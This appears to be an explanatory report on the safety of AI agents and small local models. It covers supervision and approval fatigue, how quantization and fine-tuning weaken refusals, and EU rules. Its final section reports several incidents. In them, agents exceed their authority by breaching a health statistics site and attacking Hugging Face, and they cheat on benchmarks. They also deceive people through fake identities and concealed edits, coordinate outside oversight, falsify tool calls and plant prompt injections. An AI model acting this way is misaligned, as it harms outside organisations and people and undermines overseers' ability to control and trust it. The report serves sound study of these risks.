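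Developers disclosed little about safety. For each of the 30 agents, the researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information, such as test results and protections against misuse, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 agents, and only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself instead of just the model inside it. Information was missing for 66% of entries for business agents and 60% for browser agents, the types that can act with the most autonomy, compared with 44% for chat applications. Four agents that run autonomously had no documented way for the user to stop them.

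Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and correspondence and didn't test the agents' behaviour themselves, so they may have missed tests that companies ran but didn't publish. Only four developers sent substantive corrections. The index included only agents with at least L2 autonomy, so it can't show what share of all agents have little autonomy.

### What Google's assistant asks the user

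Google has since brought background agents to many more people. Kumari reports in *Gemini Intelligence expands to India with support for devices beyond Pixels* that Google's Gemini Intelligence features for Android phones can order food, book rides and make reservations through supported apps. Google extended the features to more phones on 10 November 2026, as Thirumalai announced in *Gemini Intelligence* (2026).

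A week later, the company added background tasks to its Gemini assistant, at no charge, for what it says are hundreds of millions of people in six countries. Some advanced features are available only in the United States at first. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes how one employee used the assistant:

| Task | What Gemini did by itself | What the user decided |
|---|---|---|
| Book a car service | Phoned two dealerships, chose an appointment and added it to the calendar | Which days would suit |
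| Explain a high electricity bill | Analysed past bills and found the likely cause | Whether Gemini could log in to the electricity company's website |
| Buy a phone charger | Compared products and found a discount code | The wattage and colour |

The employee was almost an observer for the car booking, but more like a consultant for the charger. Google says Gemini won't give a business the user's payment or private account details without permission.

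Users can also set a spending cap for purchases. A cap limits what the agent is permitted to spend, so it can replace some approvals without requiring the user to watch. However, the agent can still buy the wrong charger for less than the cap. Google says that Gemini is "designed to stay within your budget", which is weaker than a guarantee.

### How people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of agent autonomy in real use. It covers the company's coding agent, Claude Code, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other developers built on Anthropic's models.

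A Claude Code turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but users can turn this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and those with 750 did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from checking each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder gave the difference in interruptions less weight, writing that experienced users "don't intervene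 much more often".

The change may also reflect who keeps using the product. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of careful supervision, since users made 17% of them because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

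Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours, meaning that the model completes tasks of that length half the time. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in people giving them more autonomy.

Among the tool calls from other developers' agents, 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. This share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, where approving every step takes longer. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible. Claude made all these classifications, and in Anthropic's checks it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls involving a person is probably lower. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where tests make mistakes easier to find than in law or medicine.

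Outside data suggest that people often don't formally review an agent's finished work. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 pull requests, or proposed changes to a shared program, that agents had written and projects had accepted in May and June 2026. GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, recorded no human reviewer for 44.3% of them. The share with a reviewer ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 88% for Cursor, though these comparisons use small samples. Some developers may also have read the code on their own computers before submitting it, which GitHub wouldn't record.

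### Approval fatigue

When an agent asks for approval again and again, people may start clicking "OK" without reading. Feng and colleagues call this rubber-stamping and see it as a particular problem for agents at L4, where the user otherwise has little to do with the work.

Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* gives a second-hand figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests. This is the number most often used as evidence of approval fatigue, but it doesn't show fatigue by itself, because most of an agent's requests may be reasonable.

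Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 20 would cause harm and another 50 would waste time. A careful user who refuses exactly those 70 approves 93% of the requests. A bored user who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but lets through about 19 of the 20 harmful actions. To measure fatigue, researchers would have to include some requests they knew to be harmful and see whether users caught fewer of them as the session went on.

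Fatigue could explain the growing use of automatic approval, but so could Anthropic's explanation that people learn to trust the agent. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, wrote in August 2026 that asking people to click "OK" every few steps "is clearly not going to result in safe behavior". He prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides which actions to allow, but points out that it would have failed to prevent the action in 11% of the cases Anthropic reported.

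Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action an agent takes. Such rules would make its product less convenient, but its objection is reasonable. If people's attention is limited, an agent should save its questions for actions that are expensive or hard to undo. That requires the agent or its harness to recognise those actions, which Feng and colleagues note can be difficult.

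### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, rank agents by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At the second level, it chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and their arguments, and at the fourth, it decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code.

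Mitchell and colleagues considered how each level affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and efficiency. More autonomy can make an agent more helpful, but it also gives errors more chances to compound and lets an attacker who takes control do more damage. Below the highest level, developers decide what code the agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code could get around limits its developers thought were secure. The researchers found no clear benefit that requires full autonomy, so they recommend agents that leave people some control.

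In 1980, American computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews prepared for war before people compared the report with other warning systems and found the error.

Part of the dispute is about the definition of full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues' description of their highest level covers a coding agent that asks permission before every command, because it writes and runs new code, but not a shopping agent that spends money unsupervised using only tools its developer wrote. Elsewhere, they define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That definition is easier to defend, but it would allow a coding agent to work freely inside a sealed test environment.

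The best reply to their argument also relies on a sealed environment. If an agent tests thousands of chip designs in a simulator overnight, its mistakes stay in the simulator, and having a person approve each test would slow the work without making anyone safer. Feng and colleagues accept that L5 agents may be justified in such cases, or where the material is so complex that a user's corrections would make the result worse. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel are stricter, and consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are completely contained, its behaviour is reliably aligned with what people want, and its capabilities are limited.

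Approval fatigue makes the reply stronger, because a person who approves everything provides very little control. The staff who caught the 1980 error could check other warning systems, while someone reviewing a permission request often has only the agent's description of what it is about to do.

Mitchell and colleagues could answer that containment can fail, and that an agent able to write any code is the most likely to escape. This is a good reason to keep people in control of agents that can reach bank accounts, power grids or weapons, but a much weaker reason to forbid an unsupervised agent in a simulator with no outside connection. A rule based on what an agent can affect and whether people can undo its mistakes would distinguish these cases better than one based on whether it writes its own code.

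## Which protections change when a model runs outside the cloud?

When a model runs on its provider's servers, every request passes through the provider's software, so the provider can block users, filter answers and look for misuse. When someone else runs the model, those protections depend on them. The model keeps what it learned in training, including any tendency to refuse harmful requests, but compression and further training can change that.

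### Protections around a hosted model

Account checks determine who can use a model. Anthropic announced that only selected and vetted partners would get access to Claude Mythos because others might use it for cybercrime, according to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*. Classifiers, usually smaller models that label text as acceptable or not, can check each request before the main model reads it and each answer before the user sees it.

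Providers can also keep logs and search them for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one account asking for thousands of slightly different messages that pretend to be from a bank. If users find wording that gets past the classifiers, the provider can suspend the accounts that used it and update the classifiers for everyone, perhaps on the same day. If that isn't enough, it can withdraw the model.

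### What survives on other hardware

The table shows what each arrangement makes possible. Phone makers and companies don't necessarily use every option.

| Protection | Model built into a phone's operating system | Open weights on a company's server | Weights on anyone's own computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks | The phone maker can choose which phones and apps get the model | The company can make staff log in | None |
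| Input and output classifiers | Possible if they fit on the phone | Possible if the company installs them | Optional, and the user can remove them |
| Misuse monitoring | Little or none when requests stay on the phone | By the company, but not by the model's developer | None |
| Logs | On the phone, if anywhere | On the company's systems | Only what the user keeps |
| Rapid correction | Through a software update | When the company installs a new version | Only for people who download the new version |
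| Withdrawal | Through a software update | By the company, for its own staff | Impossible for existing copies |

A phone maker can replace its built-in model, although a phone that stays offline will keep the old version. Classifiers that filter content are harder to provide. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* that phones lack the computing power for the strong filters that cloud services can run. Monitoring also conflicts with privacy, the main attraction of a local model, because a phone maker that never receives a user's messages can't notice when they are part of a fraud.

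A company that runs a model on its own server can keep most of the protections, but it has to provide them itself. A hospital that runs an open-weight model knows who its staff are and can log their requests. But an administrator who can copy the model file can also run it at home without these controls.

Nothing in the last column of the table restricts a user who wants to misuse the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, emphasises that this loss of control is permanent. It notes that people can copy and redistribute released weights and run them where nobody can monitor them. It also lists benefits of open weights, including privacy, a model that doesn't change, and safety research that requires access to the weights.

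### Do small models refuse less reliably?

Wang and colleagues tested 59 small models and found that 37% complied with more than half of the plainly harmful requests they received. Their evaluation first appeared in March 2025, and they have since revised it.

The small models had between 135 million and 5 billion parameters, and their training explained differences in their safety better than their size did. Google's Gemma models and Microsoft's Phi-3 models resisted comparatively well. The researchers tested only two larger models, so the study is stronger evidence that small models vary in safety than that they are all less safe than large ones.

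More recent work suggests that some small models seem safer than they are because they fail to answer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) re-examined answers that an automated judge had labelled non-harmful. Of 200 such answers in Chinese and Hindi from four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, only 40% were genuine refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of the language or didn't produce a usable answer. For models with 27 to 31 billion parameters and for closed models, 70% to 91% of the non-harmful answers were genuine refusals, depending on the language.

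If a small model gave no harmful answers in Hindi only because its Hindi was poor, a developer who improves its Hindi could make it more dangerous. A test that counts only harmful answers would not reveal this risk in advance.

Frequent refusals aren't a reliable sign of safety either. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation (r = −0.03) between how often they refused harmless requests and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests but complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. A developer choosing a small model therefore has to measure both rates.

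### How quantization changes refusals

Most people who run a model on a phone or laptop use a compressed copy, often made by someone other than the developer. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether a compressed copy that still writes well also still refuses the same requests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and compression level, using six models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

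The study included 11 builds made with AWQ or GPTQ, two methods that use sample text to choose the rounded weights. In seven of them, a standard measure of text quality fell by less than two percentage points or even rose, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least 12 points:

| Model | Method | Change in text quality, points | Change in refusals, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
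| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

Rounding a model's weights shouldn't improve its writing by eight points, so the quality measure probably missed something too. On a separate measure of refusal, which relied on a judging model, the largest changes were still 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit format for llama.cpp, changed refusals by less than three points in all six models.

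Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes, in both directions, after giving the same prompts to an original model and its 4-bit copy. On 400 jailbreak prompts, which are worded to get around a model's refusals, the copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 54 that the original had complied with and complied with 13 that the original had refused. Compliance therefore fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

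The copy hadn't become better at recognising harm. It also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks.

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. In a test where the reply had already begun to comply, the 4-bit copy continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Based on human labels, the increase was 19.4 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from 6.0 to 33.4 and the study's author was the only labeller. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

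Kaya then tested whether any weight change of the same size would have had the same effect. The test added a multiple of the rounding error E (the compressed weights minus the original weights, W) to the original model. The resulting weights, W + aE, have no error when a = 0, the normal 4-bit error when a = 1, and every error reversed when a = −1. In both affected models, compliance changed roughly in proportion to a, and reversing the errors moved the compliance estimate in the opposite direction. Random or shuffled errors of the same size had an average effect close to zero.

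The effect on refusals therefore depends on the particular pattern of rounding, and knowing that a model is 4-bit does little to predict it. With half the normal rounding error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower, although its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, had barely changed. A developer who checked only perplexity would have missed the difference.

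This result helps explain why the two studies disagree about Llama 3.2 3B. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ copies refused far less than the original. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy showed no significant change, and the GPTQ copy's rate of complying with jailbreaks fell by 5.2 points. Different prompts may account for part of the gap, but the two studies' copies also had different rounding errors, even when the method had the same name.

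Using 8 bits is safer where memory allows. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies showed a significant overall change after correction for multiple tests, though on the test with a compliant opening, their answers to 3% to 10% of prompts were labeled differently from the original's. A single prompt that works on a compressed copy but fails on the original is therefore weak evidence that compression caused damage. At 4 bits, Q4_K_M did not shift either of the two affected models, which agrees with Kadadekar's results, but Kaya still recommends comparing each copy with its original.

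Software can also compress the key-value cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested how this affects refusals, using 320 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 65.3% of them with a 16-bit cache, 65.0% at 4 bits and 34.7% at 2 bits. For Gemma 2 9B, the rates were 72.8%, 73.1% and 13.4%. An 8-bit cache lowered refusals by less than two percentage points in every model listed. The common ways of saving memory for long agent prompts therefore seem to have little effect on refusals, but extreme compression can reduce them sharply.

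### How fine-tuning changes refusals

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which can weaken its refusals. AISI writes that anyone with access to the weights can often easily reverse refusal training. People who want a model without safeguards can do this deliberately, but a business that fine-tunes a model only on its own invoices or medical records may also weaken refusals without meaning to.

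*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) reports how often five models refused harmful medical requests. Before compression, the rates ranged from 10.2% for Meditron-7B to 74.9%. BioMistral-7B had the second-lowest rate, at 30.9%. Both Meditron and BioMistral had extra training on medical text but no training to follow instructions or refuse harmful requests. Compressing Meditron to 4 bits lowered its rate further, to 7.3%.

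These results show that medical training doesn't teach a model medical ethics. No model was tested both before and after fine-tuning, so the results can't show how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens a model that already refuses harmful requests well. Belcak and colleagues propose replacing an agent's large model with several fine-tuned small ones, each of which would need such a test.

### How much harm a small model can assist

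A model may comply with a dangerous request and still give an answer that is of little use. The small models in the earlier test of factual recall answered so few questions correctly that they would be poor sources of instructions for tasks requiring expert knowledge. Wang and colleagues also found that some of the weakest models, such as the TinyLlama family, could produce harmful sentences that just repeated themselves.

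A small model's low capability protects less against fraud and harassment, which need fluent writing more than rare knowledge. At 30 tokens per second, a phone could in theory write about 13,000 messages of 200 tokens in a day, with no provider monitoring its use. Search tools can also supply knowledge the model lacks.

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best large open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

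AISI considers the comparison on long attacks weaker evidence because there were fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no active defenders. AISI warns that the estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026.

The estimate is of little use for phones because AISI tested the strongest open-weight models it could find, which are far too large to run on one. AISI also allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt at the long attacks. A phone that processed 1,000 tokens per second, about as fast as a good NPU reads short prompts, would have to run continuously for 28 hours to process that many, and it would generate tokens much more slowly. LFM3-1.7B also failed most of the command-line tasks in its developer's own tests. Adding a few months to AISI's figure therefore wouldn't give the lag for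 a phone-sized model. But a criminal group with its own server could run GLM-5.2, and nobody could withdraw the model.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

If users can undo a model's refusals, its developer can try to keep the model from learning the knowledge needed to answer dangerous requests. Data filtering does this by removing hazardous documents from the training text. Because filtering affects the weights themselves, this protection remains when the model runs outside the cloud.

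*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering training data to remove biology text that could help someone cause harm. The filtered models scored low on a test of such knowledge and kept their general abilities. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens.

That is strong resistance compared with ordinary refusal training, but training on 300 million tokens takes little computation. By the 6ND estimate, a 2.7-billion-parameter model would need about 4.9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or less than three hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. An attacker would also need suitable text, which may be harder to get than the computation. The experiment shows that filtering makes misuse harder, but not that it would stop a determined group with more data and computation.

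*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites newer studies in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more fine-tuning computation. In one of them, Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering reduced performance on the removed subject more in larger models. Filtering may therefore be less useful for a model small enough to run on a phone, perhaps because the model would have learned less about the subject anyway.

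Filtering suits specialised knowledge better than general skills. Developers can remove papers about dangerous viruses, but not everything that teaches a model to write a persuasive email. A filtered model can still read a hazardous document that a search tool puts in its context. Developers who train a small model on synthetic text from a larger one have to filter that text too, because it could reintroduce what they removed.

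### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models partly according to how much computation was used to train them, whether they run on a server or a phone. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that can generate language probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. The Act itself presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm across the EU.

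The guidelines accept the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × training tokens. Many small models now exceed the lower threshold because their developers train them on so much text:

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-350M | 0.35 billion | 28 trillion | 5.9 × 10²² | No |
| Commission's example A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | No |
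| Commission's example C | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | Yes |
| LFM3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²³ | Yes |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 2.7 billion | 34 trillion | 5.5 × 10²³ | Yes |

The Commission's 600-million-parameter example is above the threshold and its 3.8-billion-parameter example is below it, so size alone doesn't determine a model's legal status. The threshold is also only an indication. A model above it isn't general-purpose if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

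A phone-sized model is very unlikely to reach the higher threshold of 10²⁵. LFM2.5-2.6B would need about 617 trillion training tokens, 18 times as many as it had. For this threshold, a developer who starts from an existing model's weights, as in pruning, has to count the computation that trained them, but one who distils a small model doesn't have to count the computation that trained the teacher.

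The duties differ considerably between the two levels. The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets them out:

| Duty | General-purpose model | Open-source general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for developers who build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| EU representative, for foreign providers | Yes | No | Yes |
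| Copyright policy and summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

A model with open weights qualifies for the open-source exemptions only if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute it freely, its provider doesn't charge for it, and information about its architecture and use is public.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. The Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later. The thresholds could still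 change. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that experts and EU governments wanted to replace the 10²⁵ figure, but that the Commission hadn't committed to a new one.

Below 10²⁵ operations, these rules generally don't require a provider to test whether its model refuses harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes a model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. For LFM2.5-2.6B, that would be about 1.8 × 10²³ operations, nearly 40,000 times as many as the 300-million-token fine-tuning in the earlier example. If the computation used for the original training is unknown, the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. Rounding a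 model's weights takes far less computation than either limit, so these rules don't require a volunteer who publishes a 4-bit copy of a small model to check whether it still refuses what the original did.

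## What goes wrong when agents act?

A person can read a chatbot's wrong answer and ignore it. When an agent makes a mistake in a tool call, the harness carries out the call before anyone reads it, unless a person has to approve it first. If the calendar agent picks the wrong budget meeting, that meeting moves and its participants get a message.

Some actions can't be undone. If an agent reschedules a meeting and notifies the participants, the user can move the meeting back but can't take back a message they have already read. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, about 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that made 500 calls while its user slept would take about four irreversible actions.

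A mistake can also affect later steps. After moving the wrong meeting, the agent might cancel that meeting's room, book another and change the catering order. Each call would make sense given the one before, so a person who checked only the last one would find nothing wrong.

Agents fail in this way for at least four reasons, and one incident can involve several of them:

| Cause | Example with the calendar agent |
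|---|---|
| It misunderstands the request | The user means this week's budget meeting, and the agent moves next month's |
| It exceeds its authority | The calendar refuses the change, so the agent makes it with a colleague's saved password |
| Several agents produce a result nobody assigned | Two people's agents keep moving the meeting to suit their own users, and everyone invited gets dozens of messages |
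| It obeys text it was only meant to read | An invitation contains a line telling assistants to send the user's schedule to a stranger, and the agent sends it |

### Misunderstood requests

Cloud-hosted models also misunderstand requests. A home-automation system that ran entirely on hosted models turned on every light in the house when the user wanted only the living room lights on.

Sometimes the instructions are at fault. In July 2026, AISI tested how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, a misconfigured prompt led agents in some runs to conclude that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended scope. Those agents may have read the prompt correctly. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain what happened.

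### Exceeding authority

An agent can understand its task and still use means that its user or developer never allowed. For example, it may exploit a security flaw to enter a computer system without permission.

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine in Australia. The task was part of an internal test, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes what happened next, using documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent tried to get non-public data from a national health institute and failed. Early on 19 June, it turned to a statistics website for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and got in through a security flaw.

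The agent retrieved public and non-public statistics, read parts of the site's internal files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or passwords. In a statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models were trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend". The statement does not explain why the agent kept going after a refusal. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

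OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after the agent got in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it the next day. A chatbot's user at least sees the wrong answer, but the agency didn't know anything had happened until its staff found the email.

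AISI's tests in late July led to a longer and more deceptive course of action. The institute ran its challenge 122 times with seven models, and each agent had to work through a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that model providers use to block cyberattacks, to measure everything the models could do. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

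Most of these actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The agent proposed malicious code for a public open-source project, then created fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

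Two of the 19 actions came from a single run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In its account of the tests, OpenAI describes a failed attempt to host harmful code on the internet. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the runs, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

AISI's main explanation is that the agents were trying to finish a hard task and kept looking for ways to do it. Nobody had told them to deceive anyone or forbidden them to involve outsiders. AISI is unsure when the agents recognised that they were dealing with the real world, or how far they treated everything as part of a fictional test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic responded that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate such agents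 safely. The maintainer faced the same malicious code whether the agents mistook real people for characters in an exercise or knowingly deceived them, but a developer would need to correct those two faults differently.

### Failures in groups of agents

The largest incident of 2026 involved hundreds of agents. In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could all install software from the same internal server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this server to exchange messages and found a way to reach the internet through it.

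Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

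These agents were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, though some may have taken part only briefly.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Some agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Others later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

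Much of this depended on cooperation between agents. One agent posted Hugging Face credentials it had found online, and later posted a way to make the company's servers share unrelated data. After another agent repeated the method and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. METR chose 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from this coordinator, sometimes through other agents.

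Some agents even ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results could help other agents in the group. So an agent's assigned goal did not reliably predict what it would do once it joined the group.

METR found that the agents often recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope, but joined in because it might help the group's research into cheating. A few refused. OpenAI quotes one that wrote in its reasoning that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it wouldn't take part.

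OpenAI identifies four patterns behind the incident: cheating to get a better score, persisting at seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

OpenAI and METR differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, while METR found that the agents seemed more interested in learning how the scoring software worked than in stealing answers. METR's explanation fits better with OpenAI's statement that most of the agents already had the right flag. These agents expected the software to also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the attack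 couldn't have improved their scores.

METR's investigation is stronger evidence than a company's account of its own failure, but it wasn't fully independent. OpenAI set its scope and could remove confidential information, although METR says that any omission important to its conclusions is noted. The investigators also had so much text to examine that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they examined contained tool calls that an agent had falsified, though all the examples they found were small tests.

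OpenAI could have noticed the problem earlier. An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several such signs. Each might have looked like a single agent taking a shortcut.

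In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a public wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in their tests. In a similar but smaller case in AISI's tests, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for using accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an agent follows an instruction in material it was only supposed to read, such as an email or a web page. The model receives the user's request and the results of tool calls in the same context. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the user's words priority, but the model may still follow the injected instruction. An attacker can cause this without access to the agent by putting text where the agent will read it.

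The damage an agent can do depends on its tools. If a chatbot with no tools follows an instruction hidden in a document, it may write a misleading summary. An agent that can open files and send messages could give private documents to a stranger. The hidden instruction can also look harmless, such as "Forward this file to the accountant", so training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not protect it.

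The closest case in the 2026 incidents comes from the attack on Hugging Face. One agent stopped before running code on the company's servers because it had reasoned that the task didn't allow this. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent continued, calling the message an "authorization" in its reasoning, although the other agent had no authority to give one.

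The agent treated text from an unauthorised source as permission, which is also the central error in a typical prompt injection. In this case, though, no outsider had planted the message, and the agents were looking for messages from one another.

AISI also found an agent attempting prompt injection itself. It planted malicious instructions where its reasoning suggested that other AI systems would read and follow them. Malicious instructions on a public website could therefore come from another agent trying to finish its own task, as well as from a human attacker.

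These cases show that agents can obey messages from other agents and can try to exploit that obedience in others. They don't show how often an agent in ordinary use obeys text from a stranger, or whether small models do so more often than large ones.

### Tests and ordinary use

The Hugging Face, Medicare and AISI incidents all happened during tests, but they affected real people and computer systems. Some features of the tests made failures more likely than they would be in a finished product. AISI had turned off the providers' filters, and many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions.

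A rare failure can still matter in a product with many users. Suppose an agent did something like this in one of every 1,000 test runs but only one of every 100,000 ordinary sessions. With ten million sessions a day, that would be 100 cases a day. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, but that it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other conditions.

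Companies have found some incidents by auditing training and evaluation runs, but these audits can't show what agents did for customers. OpenAI discovered the Medicare incident by reviewing billions of such runs. Anthropic found cases of its own in an audit of 141,006 evaluation runs, according to The Next Web.

The Next Web also wrote that neither company had used automated detection to find an escape. That seems too strong, because OpenAI says its July investigation began with an automated security alert. But the alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

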